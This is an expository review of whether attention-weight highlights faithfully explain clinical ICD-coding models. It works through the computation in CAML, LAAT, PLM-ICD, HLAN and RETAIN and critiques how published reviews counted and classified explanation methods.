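# Attention weights as explanations of clinical text models: the evidence and the gaps in its evaluation

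## Clinical text models and what an explanation of one should show

A clinical text model is a program that uses the notes doctors and nurses write about a patient to predict which diagnosis codes belong on the record, whether the patient has a particular disease, or how likely the patient is to return to hospital. Most of these programs are now neural networks, which learn millions of numbers in training, and a person can't tell from reading those numbers why the network made a particular prediction. Many of the networks contain an attention layer, which gives each token in the note (a word or piece of a word) a weight between 0 and 1 and uses those weights to average over the tokens. Developers often highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reason for the prediction. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether those words are the reason.

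### Notes, tasks and models

The usual input is a discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay. It covers why the patient came in, what the staff did, how the patient progressed, the final diagnosis and the plan for further care. *A Hybrid Framework with Large Language Models for Rare Disease Phenotyping* (2024) counts 331,794 summaries in MIMIC-IV, the newer version of MIMIC, a public database of de-identified hospital records from Boston. They average 1,669 words and range from 87 to 29,684. They are also hard to read. Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Clinical Coding*, quote one that opens "a [xx] y/o M w/ Hep C, HTN, CKD, a/w HTN emergency", meaning a man with hepatitis C, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, admitted with a blood-pressure emergency. Clinicians also copy and paste from elsewhere in the record, so the same facts can appear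 several times.

Among clinical text tasks, assigning codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has the most research on explanations. Other tasks include diagnosis and risk prediction. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on detecting Alzheimer's disease from how people describe a picture, and on predicting from clinical notes which patients with psychosis will soon be readmitted to hospital.

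The earliest neural networks for these tasks were convolutional or recurrent. A convolutional network slides a small window along the note and computes a vector from the adjacent words inside it. CAML, a medical coding model that later benchmarks still include as a baseline, uses a window of ten words (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*). A recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, processes the words in order and carries a state forward, so a word's vector can depend on something much earlier in the note.

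Transformers, which came next, use self-attention in each layer to rebuild every token's vector from the vectors of other tokens. Developers pretrain them on large bodies of text before fitting them to a task. Self-attention needs a lot of memory on long inputs, and the first clinical transformers accepted only 512 word pieces, a fraction of a typical summary. In 2022 Dong and colleagues knew of only one study in which such a model beat convolutional networks at coding. Transformers have since done better. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) compared several models on the same summaries, with codes from the ninth revision, ICD-9. It scored them by micro-F1, which combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model found. CAML reached 57.3 out of 100, an LSTM model called LAAT 60.3, and PLM-ICD, a pretrained transformer,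 62.5. All three use label-wise attention, which gives each code its own set of weights over the note.

Large language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt, are the newest family. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that these models had become the most common type among them by 2025.

### ICD coding

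Most experiments on clinical attention weights use ICD coding, and the way that coding works affects what they can show. Hospital coders translate patients' records into ICD codes, in the United States mainly for billing and in Scotland for national health statistics. The classification is a tree with broad chapters at the top, three-character categories further down, and subcategories for details such as site or severity. The American edition, ICD-10-CM, has around 70,000 diagnosis codes. A coder reads the documents, finds candidate codes, assigns some and checks them against the official rules. In NHS Scotland this takes seven or eight minutes per case, according to Dong and colleagues.

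Nguyen and colleagues print part of a summary for a patient who had vomiting and diarrhoea, could not take her hydrocortisone and went into adrenal crisis. Her codes include a viral intestinal infection, which the note mentions in a misspelt phrase. They also include hypothyroidism and major depressive disorder. The printed passage names neither, but it lists levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and bupropion, an antidepressant. So the evidence for a code may be the name of the disease or a clue that only a reader who knows the drugs would understand.

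The main difficulty for a model is that there are many codes and few examples of most of them. The ICD-10 part of Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark holds 122,317 admissions, with an average of 16.1 codes each and 26,096 different codes in total. Half of these codes appear on three summaries or fewer, and about 6% appear only in the test portion, so the training data contain no examples of them. A label-wise attention layer has to learn separate parameters for each code, and it is hard to see how it could learn where to put its weights from two or three notes. Many researchers avoid the problem by keeping only the 50 most frequent codes, as in *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021).

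Headline scores hide this because micro-F1 pools all pairs of note and code, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages over codes, so rare and common codes count equally. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that assigned the 500 most common codes perfectly and ignored the other 8,400 or so would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 and a macro-F1 of 0.052 on MIMIC-III, the older version of the database.

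Models with label-wise attention still do worse on rare codes than on common ones. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 150 MIMIC-IV notes, chosen so that rare codes got a fair share. PLM-ICD scored 0.656 on codes with more than 1,000 training examples, the best of any system tested, but 0.227 on codes with 100 or fewer. A system that runs the language model Claude Opus 4.6 through a fixed sequence of coding steps scored 0.560 on the rare codes, but below 0.03 on a separate set of injury and external-cause codes that depend on following the guidelines through several steps. Models with label-wise attention therefore remain competitive on common codes.

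The labels need some caution. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, point out that nobody validated the MIMIC-III codes a second time, and estimate that the most frequent ones are missing from up to 35% of the records where they belong. Codes with no support in the text matter more for explanations. Coders are supposed to work from all of a patient's documents, while most models get only the discharge summary, so the text a model received may contain no evidence for a highlighting method to find, even when the code is correct. Nearly all of this data also comes from one American hospital. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) names MIMIC as the most popular data source and calls for more public data to test whether models generalise.

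### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Coders have long charts and little time. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (2022) describes explanations as a way for them to navigate a chart quickly and make fewer errors. If the software proposes hypothyroidism and highlights "levothyroxine", the coder can look at the medication list and decide. The coder needs a passage that supports the code under the coding rules. Whether the model relied on that passage matters less, because the coder can check the note. It still matters somewhat. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) lists over-trust and over-interpretation among the risks of showing explanations to coders, and a plausible highlight beside a wrong code can easily lead to both.

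Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, want explanations to help clinicians accept or reject a prediction before they act on it. But a clinician can't check a readmission score against the note, because no sentence in it settles whether the patient will be back within a month. The clinician can only use the explanation as evidence about the model, to see whether it based the score on something medically relevant or on a stray phrase from a template. If the highlighted words had little to do with how the model computed the score, they mislead the clinician about what the model relied on.

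Developers look for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on the patient's condition. An explanation that looks wrong can help them find such a bug, provided it describes the model accurately. An auditor may want to know whether the system treats ethnic groups alike, which requires evidence of how the model behaves across all patients, not just a few highlighted notes. The law may also require explanations. Jin and colleagues cite the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection regulation, though they add that the regulation's own recital on the matter never defines an explanation.

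### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A plausible explanation can be very useful to a coder even if it isn't faithful, but a developer checking whether the model relies on shortcuts needs a faithful one.

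An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a hospital adds a second network to its coding model to write one-line justifications, and trains it on justifications written by human coders. Given the code for hypothyroidism, the second network writes "patient takes levothyroxine" because a human coder would write that. The coding model may have based the code on something else, and the second network's training does not penalise the mismatch. Jacovi and Goldberg use such text generators as an example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

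A snippet from Mullenbach and colleagues' paper illustrates the reverse case. They asked a physician to rate the passages that CAML and other models selected for a code. For "systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML selected what looks like a line from a heart ultrasound report about a leaking mitral valve, and the physician did not mark it as informative. If the model had learned that ultrasound wording tends to accompany this code, and had computed its prediction from that line, the snippet would be a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a questionable association. Rejecting the snippet as a bad explanation would hide that reliance. The physician's rating cannot show whether this happened.

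Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They extend this argument to measures of how well users perform with an explanation. For example, a heat-map could colour random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every map would be false as an account of the model.

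Testing faithfulness directly is difficult too, because a model's "reasoning process" has no agreed definition. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests in the literature, without endorsing them. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions must reason alike, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Others assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Researchers who test highlighting mostly assume that some words matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the important ones should change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample, because every explanation simplifies the model and some input will always show the mismatch. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind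 of input.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model assigned the code for hypothyroidism to a particular summary. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as which words generally make it more likely to assign that code. Highlighted attention weights are local. They are also intrinsic, meaning that they come from part of the model itself, whereas a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Attention is usually compared with three post hoc methods, all of which are feature attributions, meaning that they score each token's contribution to the prediction.

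LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the note, for example by deleting words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs and uses the coefficients as the word scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores each word by its average contribution to the model's output over combinations with the other words. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the words as the players.

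Gradient attribution measures how strongly the output for a code, $S_c$, responds to a tiny change in an input feature $x_i$. The simplest score is $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline (often all zeros) to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

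The distinction between intrinsic and post hoc explanations is blurry. Tangudomkit and colleagues classify both gradients and attention as intrinsic because both use the model's internal signals, even though a gradient score requires an extra computation that the model never performs when it predicts.

The words "explainable" and "interpretable" are used even less consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. Huang and colleagues follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand by design and "explainable" for black boxes with a post hoc explanation attached. They therefore class attention as interpretable and LIME as explainable. Yet Jin and colleagues discuss LIME as an interpretability method, and Mullenbach and colleagues put "explainable" in the title of a paper about attention. Rudin's distinction is useful,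 and she uses it to argue that designers should prefer interpretable models. But people may trust attention merely because it is classed as interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim about a model until someone has tested it by the same standards as any post hoc method.

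## How attention weights are computed and turned into highlighted text

Suppose a clinical summary consists of three words, "takes levothyroxine daily", and a label-wise attention model computes the probability that the code for hypothyroidism belongs on the record. Real summaries are hundreds of times longer, but the steps are the same. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation to describe these steps for CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, because the three models differ mainly in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the text.

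### From a note to a highlighted word

1. The encoder turns each token into a vector $t_j$, which is a list of numbers (50 of them in CAML, 1,024 in the largest version of LAAT).
2. The model holds a learned vector $u$ for each code. It multiplies $u$ and $t_j$ number by number and adds up the results, which gives the token an attention score $s_j = u \cdot t_j$.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1: $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$.
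4. The model averages the token vectors using those weights, $v = \sum_j a_j t_j$. This gives one vector for the whole note, specific to this code.
5. A second learned vector for the code, $z$, turns the average into a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes that number into a probability: $p = \sigma(z \cdot v + b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

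The software assigns the code if $p$ exceeds a threshold. To produce an explanation, developers sort the note's tokens by $a_j$ and highlight a fixed number or percentage of them, starting with the highest.

Training adjusts the encoder, $u$, $z$ and $b$ together to reduce errors in the predicted codes. The standard training loss has no term for which words receive large attention weights, so it does not penalize a large weight on an irrelevant word as long as the predicted codes are correct.

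Softmax weights also depend only on the differences between token scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10. A note unrelated to the thyroid therefore still has a most attended word for hypothyroidism, and a display that colours the top five words will still colour five. This matters for ICD coding because some correct codes have no support in the discharge summary.

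### The weight is only one factor

The number that goes into the sigmoid is easy to take apart. Leaving the bias aside,

$$z \cdot v = z \cdot \sum_j a_j t_j = \sum_j a_j \,(z \cdot t_j).$$

Each token contributes its weight multiplied by $z \cdot t_j$, which measures how strongly the token's vector points towards the code. A highlight based on attention displays $a_j$ and leaves out $z \cdot t_j$. With some invented numbers for the three-word note:

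| Token | Attention score | Weight $a_j$ | $z \cdot t_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes | 2 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| levothyroxine | 1 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.734 |
| daily | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.867, which gives a probability of about 0.70. The display would highlight "takes" because it has nearly three times the weight of any other word, even though "levothyroxine" accounts for 85% of the 0.867.

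The mismatch is more striking when "takes" is deleted, because in this example removing the "reason" for the prediction makes the model more confident. If the other two vectors stay the same, softmax divides the weight of "takes" between them. The weight on "levothyroxine" rises to 0.731, the total rises to 2.19 and the probability rises to 0.90.

The second factor can also be negative, in which case the token counts against the code. The highlight looks the same either way, because attention weights are always positive. As Jin and colleagues describe, heat-maps from feature attribution methods usually use one colour for features that raise the output and another for features that suppress it. An attention heat-map can't make this distinction because it shows only the weights.

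How far apart should we expect the two factors to be in a trained model? There is some reason to expect them to agree. The effect of a small change in one attention score on the total is

$$\frac{\partial (z \cdot v)}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(z \cdot t_j - z \cdot v).$$

When a training note carries the code, training adjusts $u$ to increase the total, which tends to raise the scores of tokens whose $z \cdot t_j$ is above the weighted average and lower the others. In the example, this would shift attention from "takes" to "levothyroxine". However, the same $u$ is used for every note in the database, and a rare code produces very few of these updates. If $u$ and $z$ were the same vector, the token with the largest $z \cdot t_j$ would always get the largest weight. CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD use separate vectors, so the weights are not guaranteed to agree with $z \cdot t_j$, and only experiments on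 trained models can measure how closely they do.

Displaying $a_j (z \cdot t_j)$ instead of $a_j$ would take almost no extra computation, since the model already has both numbers when it makes the prediction. The change would fix the problem shown in the table, but not the one described next.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

The sum above divides the total among positions in the note. This would be the same as dividing it among words if each $t_j$ depended only on the word at position $j$, but the encoder adds context by building each vector from several words. Attention weights therefore apply to these vectors, while feature attribution is meant to score the words themselves.

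In CAML, the vector at each position combines information from only a ten-word window, so we can't tell from the attention weight on that position which of the ten words mattered.

LAAT's LSTM processes the note in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from anywhere in the text. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, chose this encoder deliberately. They give the example of the code for a personal history of prostate cancer, where the evidence is the heading "past medical history" and, further on, the words "prostate cancer". A ten-word window can miss the connection, but with an LSTM, the vector at "cancer" can already reflect the heading. This should help the prediction, but it makes the highlight harder to interpret. The model could put nearly all its weight on "prostate cancer", and a coder would see what looks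 like evidence for a current cancer, with no sign that the heading contributed.

PLM-ICD (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) is in between. It cuts the note into segments of 128 tokens, runs a pretrained transformer on each segment separately, and joins the resulting vectors into one long sequence for the attention layer. The transformer mixes information thoroughly within each segment but not across segments, so if the heading falls in one segment and the disease in the next, the vector for the disease contains nothing about the heading.

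Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, found an odd highlight that mixing probably explains. The label-wise attention in a PLM-ICD-type model highlighted the word "and" as evidence for the code for postoperative wound infection. Using dictionary learning, which splits each vector into a small number of recurring components called features, they found a feature for failed wound healing in the vector for "and". They repeated this on stop words (such as "and" or "the") that attention had ranked highly in a sample of 8,000 notes. For 91% of these words, the code being explained was among the ten codes most closely linked to a feature that was strongly active in the word's vector.

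Wu and colleagues attribute the odd highlights to superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has dimensions. Superposition explains how the vector for "and" can hold several meanings at once, but not how wound healing became one of them. The obvious route is self-attention, which copies content from nearby words. The 91% figure shows that the vectors contained relevant content, but it doesn't identify the words that supplied it, which a coder would want to know.

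A highlight that looks irrelevant may therefore be faithful in a narrow sense, because the model put its weight on the vector at that position and the vector contained something relevant. The display is misleading because it presents the word at that position as if it were the vector's content.

CAML's preprocessing, which LAAT and PLM-ICD largely follow, also removes any token without a letter, so it keeps "250mg" but removes "500". One snippet in the CAML paper reads "with ef of seen on recent echo". The value of the ejection fraction (EF), the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, seems to have been removed. That number may be the best evidence in the note for a heart failure code, but no method can highlight it once it has been removed.

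Text beyond the length limit can't be highlighted either. CAML cuts notes off at 2,500 tokens, LAAT at 4,000 and PLM-ICD at 3,072. PLM-ICD's tokens are often pieces of words, averaging about 1.35 per word, so the developer has to decide how to combine the pieces' weights. If a drug name is split into three pieces with weights of 0.05 each, it ranks above a whole word with a weight of 0.10 if the developer adds the weights, but below it if the developer takes the largest.

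### Layers and heads in transformers

A transformer encoder also has attention weights, which people sometimes display instead. Each layer has several heads, and for every token, each head computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the segment. The transformer in PLM-ICD has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights per segment. For a segment of 128 tokens, each table has 128 rows and 128 columns, which makes about 2.4 million weights per segment. An average MIMIC-III summary fills about 16 segments.

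A reader can't inspect 2.4 million weights, so a developer has to choose which ones to use for highlighting. Many transformer classifiers base their prediction on the vector of one special token at the start of the text, and developers often display that token's row of weights in the last layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads has its own version of that row. A display of one head's weights and a display of the average across heads are both described as "the attention weights of the model", but they can highlight different words. Suppose there are only two heads and three words, and the first head's weights are 0.70, 0.30 and 0, while the second's are 0, 0.45 and 0.55. The first head highlights the first word, and the second head highlights the third. Their average is 0.35, 0.375 and 0.275, which highlights the middle word, although neither head ranked it first.

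Choosing the layer raises a similar difficulty. A weight in the first layer refers to roughly a single word, but eleven more layers follow before the prediction. By the last layer, the weights are close to the prediction, but each refers to a vector that eleven earlier layers have mixed with information from other words. Some methods multiply the weight tables of successive layers together to trace the weights back to the input. The product also leaves out the factor that corresponds to $z \cdot t_j$, since what a head passes on depends on the vectors' content as well as on the weights.

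A further drawback for ICD coding is that self-attention weights are the same for every code, so a patient with 16 codes would get one set of highlights for all of them.

Most designers of coding models avoid this by adding a label-wise attention layer on top of the transformer. *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?* (2021) computes its label-wise weights from the last layer of BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, and PLM-ICD also attends to the encoder's final output. In their 2024 review, Huang and colleagues mention another group that added such a layer to BERT specifically to interpret its ICD-10 codes. Each code then has one obvious set of weights to display, and there is no need to average heads. However, the transformer's 144 tables still determine what each highlighted vector contains.

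### Five designs and what their authors claimed

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) set an early pattern for attention in medicine, although its model takes lists of codes from a patient's past visits as input rather than text. *Explainable automated coding of clinical notes using hierarchical label-wise attention networks* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2021) describes HLAN, which has weights for sentences as well as words.

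| Model | Encoder | Attention weights | What its paper displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN (2016) | Linear map of each visit's codes | One per visit, and one for each number in the visit's vector | Contribution of each code at each visit |
| CAML (2018) | Convolution over ten words | One per position, for each code | The phrase with the largest weight and its surroundings |
| LAAT (2020) | LSTM over the whole note | One per token, for each code | No highlighted notes |
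| HLAN (2021) | Recurrent network, sentence by sentence | One per word and one per sentence, for each code | Key words and sentences |
| PLM-ICD (2022) | Transformer over 128-token segments | One per token, for each code | No highlighted notes |

RETAIN is the oldest of the five and the most careful about what it displays. Choi and colleagues wanted to predict heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded over the previous 18 months. They kept the vectors simple, so that each visit's vector $v_j$ is just the sum of the vectors of its codes, with nothing mixed in from other visits. Two recurrent networks run backwards through the visits and produce the weights: a number $\alpha_j$ for the visit as a whole, and a list of numbers $\beta_j$ that scales each entry of $v_j$ separately. Because everything after the weights is a plain sum, the score divides exactly among the individual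 codes. For code $k$ in visit $j$ the contribution is

$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot e_k)\, x_{jk},$$

where $e_k$ is the code's vector, $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the code was recorded at that visit, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $W$ is the output layer, which does the job of $z$. This is a weight multiplied by a value, as in the decomposition above. Choi and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ on its own tells a reader which visit was influential but not why.

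The RETAIN paper claims that its model predicts about as well as an ordinary recurrent network and is as easy to interpret as traditional models. The paper's data support the claim about prediction. RETAIN's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a recurrent network. The evidence for interpretability is a single patient, whose old skin problems contributed little to the predicted risk and whose recent heart rhythm, valve and artery diagnoses contributed a lot, which is medically sensible.

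The same patient's record also shows a limit of the method. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to it, the risk fell from 0.247 to 0.217, and the contributions of the rhythm and valve diagnoses at the last visit shrank too, though those diagnoses were unchanged. The formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, but the recurrent networks compute both from the whole record. The contributions therefore add up correctly for the record as it stands, but they don't show what would happen if one entry were different.

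CAML, published two years later from the same university with one author in common, dropped the second factor. To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues find the position with the largest attention weight and print the four-word phrase there with five words on either side. They chose four words to resemble what a human reader might pick out. For an aneurysm of a visceral artery, the four-word phrase is "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", which is about as good an explanation of that code as possible.

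In the same paper, the explanations for the simpler models do use the output weights. For logistic regression, Mullenbach and colleagues add up the coefficients of the words in each phrase and print the phrase with the highest sum. For a convolutional network without attention, they add up the output weights attached to each position. Only CAML's explanation leaves out $z$, so comparing the models also means comparing two ways of building an explanation.

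Mullenbach and colleagues describe the selected phrases as the ones "most influential in the prediction", which is a claim about faithfulness. They also claim that the attention mechanism finds meaningful explanations, which is a claim about plausibility. Their evidence, one physician's ratings of 100 predicted codes, is relevant only to plausibility. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) more modestly describes the attention in DR-CAML, a variant of CAML, as an indication of which regions of the text got more weight in the final classification. It also notes that the model has over six million parameters, none of which has an intuitive meaning on its own.

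DR-CAML adds a training term to CAML for rare codes, which pulls each code's output vector towards a vector computed from its official description. In the notation above, the term acts directly on $z$ but not on $u$. It therefore helps the model recognise content relevant to a rare code, but does not directly help it place the attention weights, which users see.

HLAN grew out of a model described in *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes a Case Study on ICD Code Assignment* (2017). The earlier model condenses each sentence into a vector, then applies a separate set of attention weights over the sentences for each code. These weights can be used to highlight a sentence for a particular code, but not words within it, because the condensing step is the same for all codes. HLAN makes the word weights specific to each code too. Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues present this as a way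 to highlight both the key words and the key sentences for every code, which is attractive because a coder can find the sentence first and then the word.

In such a display, the word weights sum to 1 within each sentence, so every sentence has a brightest word, even if the sentence has almost no weight. A word with a weight of 0.9 in a sentence with a weight of 0.05 has a combined weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A word with a weight of 0.4 in a sentence with a weight of 0.5 has a combined weight of 0.2, more than four times as much, although it looks less than half as important on the word display alone. The two-level weights also still leave out the factor $z \cdot t_j$ and don't account for context within the vectors.

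The LAAT and PLM-ICD papers make no real claim about explanation. For LAAT, Vu and colleagues replaced CAML's scoring step with $s_j = u \cdot \tanh(W t_j)$, which passes each vector through one more small layer before comparing it with $u$. They say that the resulting vectors represent the important text fragments for each code, but they support the design with accuracy figures. LAAT's micro-F1 on the MIMIC-III validation notes fell from 58.1 to 43.8 when they used CAML's scoring step instead. Huang, Tsai and Chen used the same attention layer in PLM-ICD. When they removed it and classified from the special tokens instead, micro-F1 on the test notes fell from 59.8 to 48.0.

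These large differences show that label-wise attention is very useful for assigning codes, but they don't show that the weights make good explanations. A layer can improve the average vector $v$ without its largest weights falling on the words that matter most. Neither paper prints a highlighted note or tests an explanation. Later researchers, including Li and colleagues, extracted the most attended tokens from these two models and evaluated them as rationales.

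## What the reviews counted and how good the evidence is

Several reviews have examined how researchers explain language models in healthcare. In three of them, attention is the most common method or one of the most common. Far fewer papers test whether their explanations are any good. The reviews also have flaws, so their exact figures may be inaccurate.

### The 42 papers

Huang and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched Scopus, Web of Science, PubMed and the library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers from January 2018 to December 2022, starting in 2018 because transformers had appeared the year before. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained "natural language processing" or "NLP" and a healthcare term such as "medic", "clinic" or "EHR" (electronic health record). The search found 4,147 records, of which 234 remained after they discarded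 those they considered irrelevant to explanation, and 146 after they removed duplicates. They kept 110 after reading titles and abstracts, and 42 after reading the full papers. Most of the papers they dropped at the last stage either used no deep learning (25) or were themselves reviews (21).

They then sorted the explanation methods into Rudin's two classes, "interpretable" by design and "explainable" after the fact.

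| Method | Class | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Interpretable | 11 |
| Feature importance | Interpretable | 8 |
| Knowledge graph or knowledge base | Interpretable | 5 |
| Five other methods, once each | Interpretable | 5 |
| t-SNE | Explainable | 4 |
| LIME | Explainable | 3 |
| SHAP | Explainable | 3 |
| Five other methods, once each | Explainable | 5 |

"Feature importance" here includes models built on features chosen for their clinical meaning, such as phrases that psychiatrists consider relevant to readmission. A knowledge graph is a network of linked medical facts. t-SNE plots word vectors as points on a plane, with similar words close together. The table adds up to 44 uses in 42 papers because two papers used two methods each. One of these papers, by Teng and colleagues (2020), describes a coding model that uses both attention and a knowledge graph.

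Attention is the most common interpretable method in the review, but it accounts for 11 out of 29, or 38%, rather than "most" as Huang and colleagues write. Its use also depends heavily on the task. Five of the six papers on medical coding use attention, compared with six of the other 36. The six outside coding deal with hospital admissions, long COVID, chronic cough, Alzheimer's disease, depression and mental health treatment. Attention looks like the default explanation in coding and a minority choice elsewhere, although six coding papers is a small sample.

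Thirty-seven papers use local methods, which explain single predictions, and only five use a global method, such as a causal graph.

### What the search missed

Huang and colleagues cut the 4,147 records from their search to 234, removing 94% of them. They don't give the terms or rules they used to do this, so nobody can repeat it. They also don't report how often the reviewers agreed when screening the remaining papers.

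The review has some surprising omissions, including CAML, a 2018 model that is probably the best-known attention model for clinical notes and has "explainable" in its paper's title. It is not among the 42 papers, and the review doesn't cite it anywhere. The likely cause is the first half of the search string, which would not match a paper that describes its subject as "clinical text" and never uses the phrase "natural language processing" in its abstract.

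The omission of *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (2022) matters more, because the paper is entirely about whether explanations are useful to people who assign codes. Huang and colleagues cite it in their introduction as an example of progress in healthcare language processing but don't include it in the count. If the search missed papers like this one, the review underestimates how many researchers have evaluated explanations.

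The reviewers meant to focus on health records, but the 42 papers they included also cover a detector of fake news about COVID-19, an analysis of tweets about the pandemic, and a system that scores requests for proposals. A percentage calculated over all 42 therefore doesn't describe clinical text models in particular.

The review is also limited by its search window, which closed in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues published the review in May 2024. Of the models in the 42 papers, 17 were convolutional or recurrent and 14 were BERT-type transformers. The review's closing pages recommend explanation methods for large language models as future work, but the reviewers did not find such methods in the papers. Research on ICD-10 coding has since shifted towards large language models, so the count describes an earlier state of the field.

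### Attention as an "interpretable" method

Huang and colleagues report 29 uses of interpretable methods and 15 of explainable ones, and they describe a clear trend towards interpretable AI. This result depends on their classing attention as interpretable. If the 11 uses of attention were classed as explainable instead, the count would be 18 interpretable and 26 explainable.

There is a good case for moving them. Rudin's category is for models that people can understand by design, and the same review gives two reasons why attention falls short of this. A heat-map shows which words the model "looks at" but not how it interprets them, and the weights do not correlate linearly with the model's outputs. Huang and colleagues write that these limitations "currently compromise" interpretation by attention. They still count attention as interpretable throughout and recommend it for interpreting models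 that combine text with images and genetic data.

The objection about linearity may understate the problem. A display that highlights the five most attended words uses only the order of the weights. The weights could rise nonlinearly with a word's influence, correlate poorly with it on a linear measure, and still pick out the right five words. An error in the order, like the one between "takes" and "levothyroxine" in the invented three-word note, is much worse.

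In 2021, Jin and colleagues had already described as "naive" the assumption that a high attention weight means the feature was important for the prediction. They reason that the vectors being weighted often already combine several parts of the input, which is also true of CAML, with its ten-word window, and of transformers. The same survey praises RETAIN for producing good explanations without losing accuracy. This is consistent with the warning because RETAIN displays contributions rather than attention weights alone, but a hurried reader could easily take the praise as an endorsement of attention in general.

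Many researchers use attention as an explanation partly because it takes little extra work. Label-wise attention makes coding models considerably more accurate, as the experiments with LAAT and PLM-ICD showed, and a designer who adds it for that reason also gets a set of weights for every medical code. Printing a highlighted note takes only a few more lines of code, whereas LIME needs many extra runs of the model for each note. The number of papers that use attention therefore reflects its convenience and its effect on accuracy, and would be just as high if the highlighted words had little to do with the predictions.

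The way reviewers select papers can add to the effect. Amjad, Ashraf and colleagues surveyed explanations in language processing for clinical decision support and also found that attention was the dominant approach. They kept 16 of 26 relevant papers. The exclusions included papers whose models had no built-in component for explanation, which describes most work that uses LIME or SHAP, so few alternatives to attention remained. They also excluded papers that took their explanations directly from medical experts, which is reasonable in a survey of automatic methods but may have removed some of the work in which clinicians were most involved.

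### Private data and missing code

Of the 42 papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 32 used private data, most often hospital records. Only five made their code available. MIMIC was the most common public source, used in five papers.

Of the 11 attention papers, seven used only private data, and only the HLAN paper, which used MIMIC-III, shared its code. Anyone who wanted to examine the attention weights in one of the other ten would first have to rebuild the model from its description, and in seven cases would have no notes to train it on.

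These gaps hinder research on faithfulness more than research on plausibility. A physician can judge whether a highlighted phrase is convincing by reading it in the published paper. To find out whether the phrase determined the prediction, a researcher needs the notes and the trained model, so that they can run the model with the phrase deleted, for example, and see what changes. Shared code may not be enough, because training starts from random numbers, and a retrained model can assign different attention weights to the same note than the model explained in the paper.

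Hospitals have good reasons to keep patients' notes private, and Huang and colleagues mention the legal obstacles to sharing them. These reasons don't apply to the code in the same way. The developers can still test their own explanations before they publish, because they have both the notes and the trained model.

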